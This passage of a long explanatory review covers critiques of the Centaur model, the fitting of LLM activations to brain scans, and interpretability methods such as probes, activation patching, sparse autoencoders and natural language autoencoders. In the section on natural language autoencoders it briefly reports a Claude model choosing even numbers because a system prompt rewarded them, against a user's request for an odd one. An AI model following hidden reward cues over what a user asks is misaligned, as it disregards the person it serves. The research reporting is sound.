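Centaur probably fails in these ways because it learned only from records of human choices. In those records, people who have pressed the same key many times usually press it again. When Centaur plays by itself, its own choices become part of the text it reads, so an early run of identical choices is likely to continue.

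### Taking away the instructions

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still did well after they removed crucial information from the instructions. Liu and Ding later went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), altering the text Centaur received in the four tasks on which it best matched people. They give the example of a gardening task, in which participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens.

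| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| The record of the session, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| A false instruction always to answer J, then the record of the session | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys the participant pressed | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions. They also report that every alteration made its predictions worse, so it was making some use of what they removed.

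Removing the instructions is a weak test, because the record of the session often reveals what the task is. In the gardening task, for example, the record includes feedback on how many points the participant would have won by planting a tree they rejected. The test with a false instruction, to always press J, is also hard to interpret. The record shows that the participant did not always press J, so a model trained to predict that participant should ignore the instruction, whereas a simulated volunteer who had really received it should have pressed J.

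The most informative result comes from giving Centaur only the key presses. These contain no information about trees or gardens, but on two of the tasks Centaur still beat models that had all the details. People often repeat or alternate their choices for reasons unrelated to the task, and Centaur can learn these habits. Part of its lead over the specialised models on those tasks therefore comes from patterns that those models were not designed to explain.

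### Missing mechanisms

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They work on cognitive architectures, which are programs that specify how parts of the mind, such as memory and decision-making, work together across many tasks. The best-known are ACT-R and Soar.

Orr and colleagues argue, among other things, that a good theory rules out some results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed. Orr and colleagues think that a model like Centaur could reproduce either pattern if the data contained it. They note that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for each choice in Psych-101. That ratio exaggerates Centaur's freedom to fit the data, because training on Psych-101 adjusted only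 about 10 parameters for each choice and left the rest fixed.

Centaur, as trained, predicted the human players better than the artificial ones. That result does not answer the objection from Orr and colleagues, which is about what the same method would produce from other data. A direct test would be to fine-tune another copy of Llama on invented data in which longer lists are easier to remember. If it learned the invented data as readily as real data, we could learn little from Centaur's success about why human memory works as it does.

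They also ask what psychologists would have learned if Centaur had predicted badly. The fault might have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion parameters, none of which represents a claim about the mind. They conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong". The clearest problem with its opacity is that a bad prediction does not lead to any particular question about people. By contrast, if people don't behave as the two-equation slot machine model predicts, a psychologist can ask whether they fail to learn from surprises or learn at a changing rate.

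Another of their objections would apply even to a transparent model. Centaur reads a description of an experiment, whereas the original participants may have seen colours flash on a screen and had to react quickly. Nobody has checked whether people behave the same way when they read the text version. If they behave differently, Centaur was not doing the same task as the participants.

### The LAPITHS study

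*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking whether human-like performance justifies claims about human-like thinking. The method is named after the Lapiths, who fought the centaurs in Greek myth. The paper applies it to Centaur's results on the two-step task in three ways.

The researchers first tried to match Centaur's predictions with ordinary LLMs that had not been fine-tuned on Psych-101: Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt. Here the information described how the spaceships and aliens behaved on each trial.

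The companies that host these models did not consistently provide probabilities, so Da Pelo and colleagues estimated them. They asked each model for the same decision 150 times and counted how often it gave the human answer. If 90 of the 150 answers matched, they took the probability to be 0.6. They repeated this for 300 decisions.

| Model | Score on the two-step task |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
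| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval | 0.58 |
| Specialised cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 |

Binz and colleagues published the scores for Centaur, the specialised model and Llama 3.1. The gap between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), and Da Pelo and colleagues infer that a human-like fit is not unique to Centaur. But they say their estimates allow only a descriptive comparison with Centaur's score, which comes directly from its probabilities.

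The sampling is a bigger problem than this caveat suggests. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. At that setting, a model is supposed to give its most probable answer every time. Any variation comes from irregularities in how the servers run the model and need not reflect the probabilities the researchers wanted to measure.

The retrieved information is a more serious problem because it included the outcome of the current trial. The models could look up which alien was about to hand over treasure, which no human participant could do. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the score of Llama 4 Maverick rose to 0.669 and that of GPT-5.1 to 0.688, where random guessing gives 0.693. Without it, these two models could hardly predict people's choices. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary LLMs can easily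 match Centaur, and the control suggests that fine-tuning on human choices gave Centaur something these models lacked.

For the brain-imaging comparison, Da Pelo and colleagues asked three of the models to write down a predicted activity level for each of 14 brain regions at every decision. The average correlation with the human scans was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1, though the predicted magnitudes were often far off.

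These correlations are much higher than Centaur's 0.37, but they measure something else. Centaur's figure reflects how well its activations tracked changes within each region over time. The new correlations are calculated across regions at a single moment, and the prompt contained an example of typical values. Suppose the example gives three regions the values 2, 1.5 and 0.2, and their actual values at some later decision are 1.8, 1.6 and 0.3. A model that copies the example gets a correlation of 0.99 without predicting anything about that decision. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that copying may account for part of the agreement. Their result is a good reason to be cautious about correlations across regions, but it does little to weaken Centaur's result.

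### Scoring cognitive plausibility

The third part of LAPITHS is the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which rates how plausible a system is as a model of cognition on a scale from 0 to 1:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance match

Da Pelo and colleagues give structure the largest weight because they want to know whether a model works as people do. They took four requirements from research on how people perform the two-step task.

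| Requirement | Weight | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|
| Learning gradually from each outcome | 1/3 | 0 |
| Using a map of where each first choice leads | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeping information in memory until the outcome arrives | 1/6 | 1 |
| Having a limited memory | 1/6 | 0 |

The weighted total, S, is 0.17. They convert it into a ratio of unmet to met requirements, (1 − S)/(S + 0.01) = 4.72, and then into a structure score of 1/(1 + 4.72) = 0.17, so the second step nearly reverses the first.

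Generality is 0.37, because Centaur can handle numbers, reasoning and language but cannot see, sense or move. Performance match is 0.96, the average of 0.93 for predicting choices and 1 for making human-like errors. It leaves out response times. Binz and colleagues had found that people respond more slowly when Centaur is less certain what they will choose, but Da Pelo and colleagues object that this certainty is calculated from the same choice probabilities and so is not separate evidence about timing. The overall score is

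0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

Changing the weights by up to 30% gives Centaur scores between 0.32 and 0.51. Da Pelo and colleagues score only Centaur, so there is no rival's score for comparison.

The zeros for learning and for using a map deserve more scrutiny than the weights. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur no credit for learning because its parameters stay fixed during a session. But the two-equation slot machine model also keeps its learning rate fixed and updates only Q, the expected value of each machine. Centaur's activations also change after every outcome, and some of them might rise and fall as Q does. Others might represent where each spaceship usually goes. Da Pelo and colleagues inferred that Centaur lacks these mechanisms from its general design, without examining its activations.

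Nobody has shown that Centaur has them either. If it had both, its structure score would be about 0.83 and its overall score about 0.75. Because Centaur is opaque, its overall score could therefore lie between 0.42 and 0.75, a wider range than Da Pelo and colleagues obtained by changing the weights.

### Has the Centaur team replied?

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a detailed reply to any of these critiques, although Binz gave Namazova and colleagues feedback on using and evaluating the model. Binz and colleagues had already made their claims more modest before most of the criticism appeared. According to Orr and colleagues, the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), presented the model as the first true unified model of human cognition. The *Nature* article makes no claim that strong, and describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as a task for future research.

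Binz and colleagues also anticipate some of the objections. They propose to examine Centaur's internal representations, form hypotheses about people from what they find, and test those hypotheses in new experiments. They also describe using Centaur to help find a simpler model that psychologists can read. They acknowledge that Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, has little information about individual differences, and draws too heavily on Western, educated populations.

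Binz and colleagues also expected hostility, recalling an old worry that psychologists would attack any unified model. One proposed remedy was a "cognitive decathlon", in which rival models are compared across ten experiments. Binz and colleagues say that Centaur won the equivalent of 16 decathlons. Orr and colleagues respond that the comparison included no models based on cognitive architectures.

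### Which failures come from opacity?

Most of the failures that critics found could also occur in a model that everyone understands. The model that always repeats its last choice is completely transparent, but it never adapts when the slot machines change. The specialised model for three slot machines was almost useless, although psychologists could read its equations. A short program that stores digits in a list would also remember 256 of them. These models fail to generalise or to reproduce human limits, and making Centaur transparent would not by itself correct such failures.

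Opacity makes such failures harder to diagnose. If the two-equation model fails to switch machines, a researcher can check whether its learning rate is too low, raise it and run the model again. Namazova and colleagues could see that Centaur sometimes stayed with the wrong machine, but they could not tell whether it had failed to encode the losses or had encoded them without changing its choice, two faults that would need different corrections.

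Opacity also makes Centaur's successes harder to use. Its score on the magic-carpet task shows that people's choices contain regularities that the specialised model misses. These might concern how people learn, how they plan, or merely how often they press the same key twice. Liu and Ding could isolate the key presses by deleting everything else from the text, but researchers can't separate planning from learning that way. They would have to design new experiments or examine Centaur's activations.

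## Does a match with brain activity show a shared mechanism?

Many procedures can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have also looked for evidence in the brain. They usually build an encoding model, a formula that predicts brain activity from an LLM's activations. Binz and colleagues used this method to compare Centaur with brain scans. Encoding models often predict brain activity well, but researchers disagree about why.

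### Building an encoding model

Researchers first record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text. With fMRI, they get a series of measurements for each of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. They then give the same text to an LLM and record the activations in one of its layers. GPT2-XL, an LLM from 2019 that many of these studies use, has 1,600 activations per token in each layer. For each voxel, the researchers fit a weight w to every activation x:

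predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

If they have only 300 sentences to fit 1,600 weights, countless sets of weights will reproduce the data perfectly, noise included. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which is a regularised method, meaning that it penalises large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, so the formula fits less of the noise in the data. Finally, the researchers use the formula to predict responses to text they left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.

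*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), a typical example, uses brain recordings of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. It uses nine stories to fit the formula and another to test it. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the formula predicts each scan from the words people heard about 2 to 8 seconds earlier.

### The noise ceiling

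Even a perfect model could not predict a noisy recording exactly. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. If an encoding model's correlation is 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.40, its normalised score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

A model with a correlation of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.40 scores 0.75, but it explains only 56% of the variation that can be explained, not 75%. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which here is 0.09 out of a possible 0.16. The score also depends on a ceiling that researchers can only estimate. If the true ceiling were 0.60, the same correlation would give a score of 0.50.

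### A near-perfect score

In the most influential study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. Two sets came from fMRI scans, one of ten people reading short passages and the other of five people listening to stories. The third came from electrodes on the surface of the brain in five people reading single sentences. The researchers fitted each encoding model to 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%, doing this five times with different test material.

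GPT2-XL scored close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44, but performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is itself optimised for prediction. Even before training, with random parameters, GPT2-XL averaged about 51%. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the network's design might already resemble the brain in some way.

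The near-perfect score is relative to a low ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling by predicting one person's responses from other people's, and for the passages it was 0.32. A model that reached it would explain about 10% of the variation in the recordings.

### Predicting the brain without any language

A bigger problem was that Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage might be used for fitting and the third for testing. Brain recordings made close together tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If someone was unusually alert during one passage, all four responses might be high. An encoding model could then predict the third response using only information about which passage the sentence came from.

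Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, tested this with a model that contains no information about words. It gives sentences from the same passage similar codes and sentences from different passages unrelated codes. When the data were divided randomly, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three sets of recordings.

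When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the wordless model predicted nothing, as its design guarantees. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed well above zero. However, several of the original conclusions did not hold. LLMs that were better at predicting the next word were no longer reliably better at predicting brain activity. For the passages, the pattern across GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers now doing best instead of the early and late ones.

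The same team had already asked what the remaining predictions depend on. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT2-XL with much simpler descriptions of the passages, which came from two experiments. One description used only the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. Another added static word embeddings, which give a word such as "bat" the same vector wherever it appears.

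| What the encoding model used | Variation explained, first experiment | Variation explained, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Length, position and static word embeddings | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| All of these, plus word senses and grammar | 3.2% | 4.5% |

In the second experiment, the simple description did better than GPT2-XL. Hadidi and colleagues also measured how much the two overlapped. Suppose simple features explain 3% of the variation, GPT2-XL explains 4%, and together they explain 5%. GPT2-XL then adds 2 points, which is half of its own 4, so the simple features account for the other half. By this measure, simple features accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in each set of recordings. For the untrained GPT2-XL, position and the number of words alone accounted for more than 98%, which removes the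 main reason for thinking its design resembles the brain.

Some of these simple features still concern language. Static word embeddings carry a lot of information about meaning. Even position may matter to comprehension, because activity at many of the electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate such effects from a response to position itself. They also note that noisy data and small samples may put large models at a disadvantage. They have shown that researchers cannot tell from these recordings which features of an LLM match the brain, which is a weaker claim than that LLMs and brains have nothing in common.

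### How far does the correction reach?

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of the paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He called its main criticism "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. Many other research groups had always held out continuous stretches of text or whole stories. Some of them had also found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores, one of them in a study that scanned about 100 people. Nastase thought the short passages and isolated sentences might be part of the problem, since they give an LLM little context. In the published paper, Hadidi and colleagues are careful not to generalize this way. They reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found that only one had divided its data at random.

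A better test uses longer stories and more people. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half in Mandarin, English or French. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages. But models that take context into account did not consistently beat static word embeddings, and the researchers found little evidence that deeper layers correspond to later stages of processing in the brain. The models' surprisal did not explain which layers matched best either. Yang and colleagues conclude that the match is robust but is weaker evidence of shared computation than many researchers had assumed. Their main models were versions of BERT, an older design that reads text in both directions,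 though they also checked models that predict the next word.

Other recent work gives reasons to take the match seriously. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that it survives different ways of measuring similarity and depends on training with human language, so not just any large network would produce it. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained LLMs to predict brain activity badly while still modelling text well. On more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than similar models that had not been made worse at predicting brain activity. Xiao, Du and Lin, in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, also report a partial match with brain activity during deductive reasoning.

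Merlin and Toneva's experiment is the most informative of these because it changed the model's match with brain activity and measured the consequences. It suggests that whatever lets an LLM predict brain activity is also useful for understanding language. That could still be something like word meanings, which any system that handles language needs to represent. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers a similar explanation for why models trained to predict words match the brain. Such training may lead a model to discover generally useful features of language, which the brain could have acquired without prediction.

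### Two black boxes and a fitted map

Suppose a voxel's response simply equals the amount of talk about food in the text. An LLM has two activations that mix food with position in the passage:

x₁ = food + position

x₂ = food − position

The regression will fit the voxel perfectly with 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, because the two position terms cancel out. A second LLM with a single activation for food would also predict the voxel perfectly, with a weight of 1. The fitted map doesn't show how the two LLMs differ, how either one detects food, or whether the brain detects it in the same way. The researcher also can't tell from the weights of 0.5 that food is what matters without already knowing what x₁ and x₂ represent.

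In a real LLM, it is much harder to identify what predicts brain activity. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that one layer may contain thousands of features, any combination of which could support the prediction. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, warn that researchers may be replacing one black box, the brain, with another of similar complexity.

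A flexible map can even make the wrong model fit best. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, studied this with 20 models of vision and 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements, so they knew which model had produced them, and then fitted all 20 models to those judgements. The model that fitted best was not always the one that had produced the data. When the judgements come from real people, researchers don't know the right model in advance, and it may not be among the candidates.

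Vision researchers know roughly which stages of processing to look for in the brain. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), too little is known about the stages of language processing for researchers to have an established standard for a successful mapping. Matching brain activity is therefore a weak test in the same sense as matching behaviour in the earlier calculation, because models with quite different mechanisms can pass it.

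### From an encoding model to a hypothesis in words

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, found a way to use an encoding model without understanding it. They fitted an encoding model to every voxel in scans of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories. They ran a large catalogue of short phrases through each model to find the phrases with the highest predicted responses. An LLM summarised those phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation". This summary is a hypothesis about what makes the voxel respond.

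So far, the hypothesis only describes the encoding model. To test it on the brain, the researchers had an LLM write new stories in which each paragraph focused on what one voxel was hypothesized to respond to. The same three people read the stories in the scanner. If the hypothesis was right, the voxel should have responded more to the paragraph written for it than to the others.

They tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraphs, and the average increase across all 51 was about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that the largest achievable increase was typically between 0.4 and 0.7, so the short phrases captured part of what excites a voxel but left out a good deal. The method worked better where encoding models built from two different LLMs predicted that the same phrases would excite a voxel. Researchers can therefore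 compare these predictions before the scan to spot hypotheses that may reflect a quirk of one LLM.

Researchers can also use the method to look for differences between similar brain regions. Three regions are known to respond to places, and the first set of stories activated all of them. Antonello and colleagues then searched for descriptions that would activate one region more than the other two. Location names worked for the retrosplenial cortex and, oddly, unappetising foods worked for the parahippocampal place area. The best candidate for the occipital place area, spatial positions and directions, activated all three regions.

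The researchers tested small patches of the prefrontal cortex that nobody had previously singled out. In one person, 47 of 73 patches responded as predicted, but in another only 21 of 128 did. Some of the patches that responded as predicted were in similar places in both people, including patches that responded to one person recognising another (as in "the guard spotted us") and to times of day.

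They also tried to separate five regions of the brain's language network and found no story that would activate one while suppressing the rest. They take this as strong support for the view that the five have the same function. It is weaker evidence than the positive results, because a failed search may only mean that the method missed a difference. The method also found no description specific to the occipital place area, even though the other two results show that this region responds somewhat differently from its counterparts.

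The LLM's opacity does little harm in these experiments because the hypothesis is stated in plain words and the evidence for it comes from people reading stories. That evidence would hold even if the LLM worked nothing like a brain. Anna's twin was useful in the same way, as a source of ideas to test on Anna.

A phrase such as "food preparation" describes what a voxel responds to, but not how the brain recognises that a sentence is about cooking or what it does with the information. The phrase may also be wrong. One hypothesis was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any patch of brain is devoted to birthdays. They think the voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings, which a story about a birthday would also contain. A different encoding model might have produced another phrase that worked equally well, and a voxel that responds to several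 unrelated things has no single correct phrase. Testing more stories could settle some of these questions. Learning how the LLM recognises talk of food, and whether people do it in a similar way, would require examining the LLM's internals.

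## How do researchers look inside a model, and can the results be trusted?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter the internals of a trained network to try to work out which procedures it follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions.

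In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) point out that describing an LLM's procedure resembles cognitive modelling, because a good description has to reproduce the LLM's answers and also predict what happens when someone alters its activations.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether an LLM playing the slot machine task keeps track of which machine has paid more. They have it play thousands of games, record the activations at one layer just before each choice, and label each set of activations "A" or "B" for the machine that has paid more so far. They then fit a weight to each activation, so that the weighted sum is positive for A and negative for B, and test the weights on new games. Cox and colleagues used a probe of this kind to look for an LLM's answer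 before it had written any reasoning.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the LLM uses it. Budding and Zednik give the example of a unit in an image network that is active whenever a cat's pointy ears are visible but may play no role in producing the answer "cat". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets a higher standard for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information to do the task, and the part must be able to get it wrong.

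A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself. If the activations merely list the payouts so far, a large probe could add them up and identify the leading machine, even if the LLM never did. One safeguard is to train the same probe on meaningless labels. If it learns those just as well, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the LLM. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers proposed several such safeguards but never agreed on how complicated a probe should be.

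### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. Researchers run the LLM on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes.

Suppose slot machine A has just won in the original prompt and has just lost in the altered one. Before it computes probabilities, an LLM gives every token a score. The score for "A" minus the score for "B" is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one. The researchers run the altered prompt again, but restore one activation to the value it had on the original. The difference rises to 2.5, so this activation recovers

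(2.5 − (−2))/(4 − (−2)) = 4.5/6 = 0.75

or 75% of the effect. By repeating this for other layers and tokens, they can map where the information about the last payout travels.

The percentage depends on the scale researchers use. If "A" and "B" are the only plausible answers, the three score differences correspond to probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92% for A. Measured in probabilities, the same activation recovers 93% of the effect. The percentages for different activations also don't have to add up to 100%. If two activations carry the same information and the LLM needs only one, restoring either may recover the whole effect. If it needs both, restoring either alone may recover nothing.

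Patching also shows where something important happens but not what it is. The restored activation might represent A's last payout, A's average payout or a decision to answer "A", since all three differ between the prompts. Researchers can separate these possibilities with better pairs of prompts, such as two games in which A has just won but its total payouts differ. Patching cannot detect anything that both prompts share, such as a representation of the task as a game.

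### Sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, a single activation usually takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations in a layer, h, as a sum of directions d, each with a strength f that cannot be negative:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

It can have many more directions than the layer has activations, but its training discourages it from using many at once. Training minimises

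squared error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where a larger λ leads to fewer active directions. People, or another LLM, then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and give it a label. Using this method on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Blopig's *Peering Inside the Black Box* describes what happened when the researchers fixed that feature at a very high value. The model steered every conversation back to the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

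The penalty on strengths can produce misleading features. In the earlier two-dimensional example, baseball was the direction (1, 0) and tax was (−0.5, 0.87). A text about the tax on baseball tickets is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). A sparse autoencoder can represent it by using both directions at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But if it has a spare direction, it can set that one to (0.5, 0.87) and reduce the penalty to λ. The baseball feature will then be inactive on this text, and a researcher who relies on it may conclude that the LLM did not represent baseball. This problem is called absorption. A related problem is feature splitting, in which one broad feature breaks up into several narrow ones. The list of features therefore depends partly on how many directions the researchers allow.

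The labels researchers give to features can also mislead. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that researchers usually test a label by using it to predict when the feature will be active. A label may pass this test because it names something that often accompanies what the feature tracks, and then fail on a different kind of text. Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variant.

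### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to study how a model gets from one feature to the next, which a list of features does not show. They train a replacement model that imitates the original but computes with sparse features. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and draw the result as an attribution graph.

Šekrst and Geld describe how Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

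The graph describes the replacement model, which might produce the same answers as the original by different steps. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists' use of laboratory animals, where conclusions about people depend on a similarity that researchers seldom test. The swap partly answers this objection, because it changed the output of the original model. If the graph had been wrong about Texas, the swap would probably not have produced "Sacramento". However, each prompt takes researchers a lot of work, and Anthropic's 2025 summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, acknowledges that the method reveals only part of what happens.

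### Causal abstraction

Ku and colleagues place activation patching and sparse autoencoders at Marr's implementation level, alongside recordings from brain cells. Causal abstraction connects that level to the algorithmic one. Researchers who use it start with a simple algorithm, as psychologists often do, and test whether the network follows it.

In one task, people see two pairs of shapes and say whether both pairs show the same relation. Two stars and two circles get a "yes", because the shapes match in both pairs. So do a star with a square and a circle with a triangle, because the shapes differ in both. Psychologists have used versions of this task to study abstract thought in infants and chimpanzees. A simple algorithm for it is:

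B₁ = whether the first pair match

B₂ = whether the second pair match

answer = "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same, otherwise "no"

An interchange intervention runs a system on one input while setting part of the system to the value it would have had on another input. Suppose the input is two stars and two circles, but B₁ takes its value from an input whose first pair was a star and a square. The algorithm now answers "no", although both pairs in the actual input match. Researchers then use activation patching to make the corresponding change in the network, replacing the activations they think represent B₁ with those from the other input. If the network follows the algorithm, they expect its answer to change to "no" too.

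Geiger and colleagues state the general condition for an algorithm H to count as a description of a network L. There must be a way of translating the network's states into the algorithm's states, τ, and the network's interventions into the algorithm's interventions, ω, such that

τ(Run(L after intervention i)) = Run(H after intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and applying it to the algorithm. Real networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) concentrated on swaps that should change the answer, because a network can pass the others by ignoring the swap.

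Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that learned the shapes task and did follow this algorithm. They could not find B₁ in any group of individual activations, but they found it after rotating the activation space. The earlier voxel example shows why rotating helps. x₁ was food + position and x₂ was food − position, so swapping x₁ alone would change both food and position. Swapping x₁ + x₂ while keeping x₁ − x₂ fixed changes only food.

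A psychologist could test the two-equation slot machine model in the same way. In that model, the expected value of A after one play is 0.65 if the player won and 0.35 if not. If the LLM has activations that represent this value, replacing those from a winning game with those from a losing game should reduce the probability of choosing A from 0.68 to 0.32. This test could settle whether Centaur updates a value after each outcome. Da Pelo and colleagues judged that only from Centaur's general design.

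### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. They adapt two copies of the LLM they want to study. The verbalizer receives activations from one layer and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

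1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)/(average squared error of always guessing the mean)

This objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another LLM, and by penalising the verbalizer for departing too far from that style.

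The method is useful when researchers do not know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

Researchers can also edit a description and test whether the edit changes the model's behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude almost always chose an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's own activations, it chose odd numbers much more often. They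 acknowledge that the original behaviour was brittle and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public service.

The method's main weakness is that the verbalizer invents details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They had one LLM read each description and pick the text's true continuation from ten options, and had another check the description's claims against the text.

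| Model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims that the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be mostly wrong and still useful, because a false detail may be a good clue. One text stated that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they reveal that the text is about somebody's real name, and two of them sound a little like Grizzell. The figures also don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the activations, which might represent something the LLM expects but the text never mentions.

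Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. The description need not be true, just as a shelf mark leads a librarian to the right book without describing its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that individual claims in the descriptions are unreliable. They look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true, and confirm important findings by other methods. They also found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which should encourage accuracy. However, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training, and it rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on other models. Lek and colleagues limited the rise by changing what the training rewards.

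Even an accurate description would list only what one layer represents at one moment. Psychologists most want to know which algorithms a model uses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot currently reveal them.

### The microprocessor study

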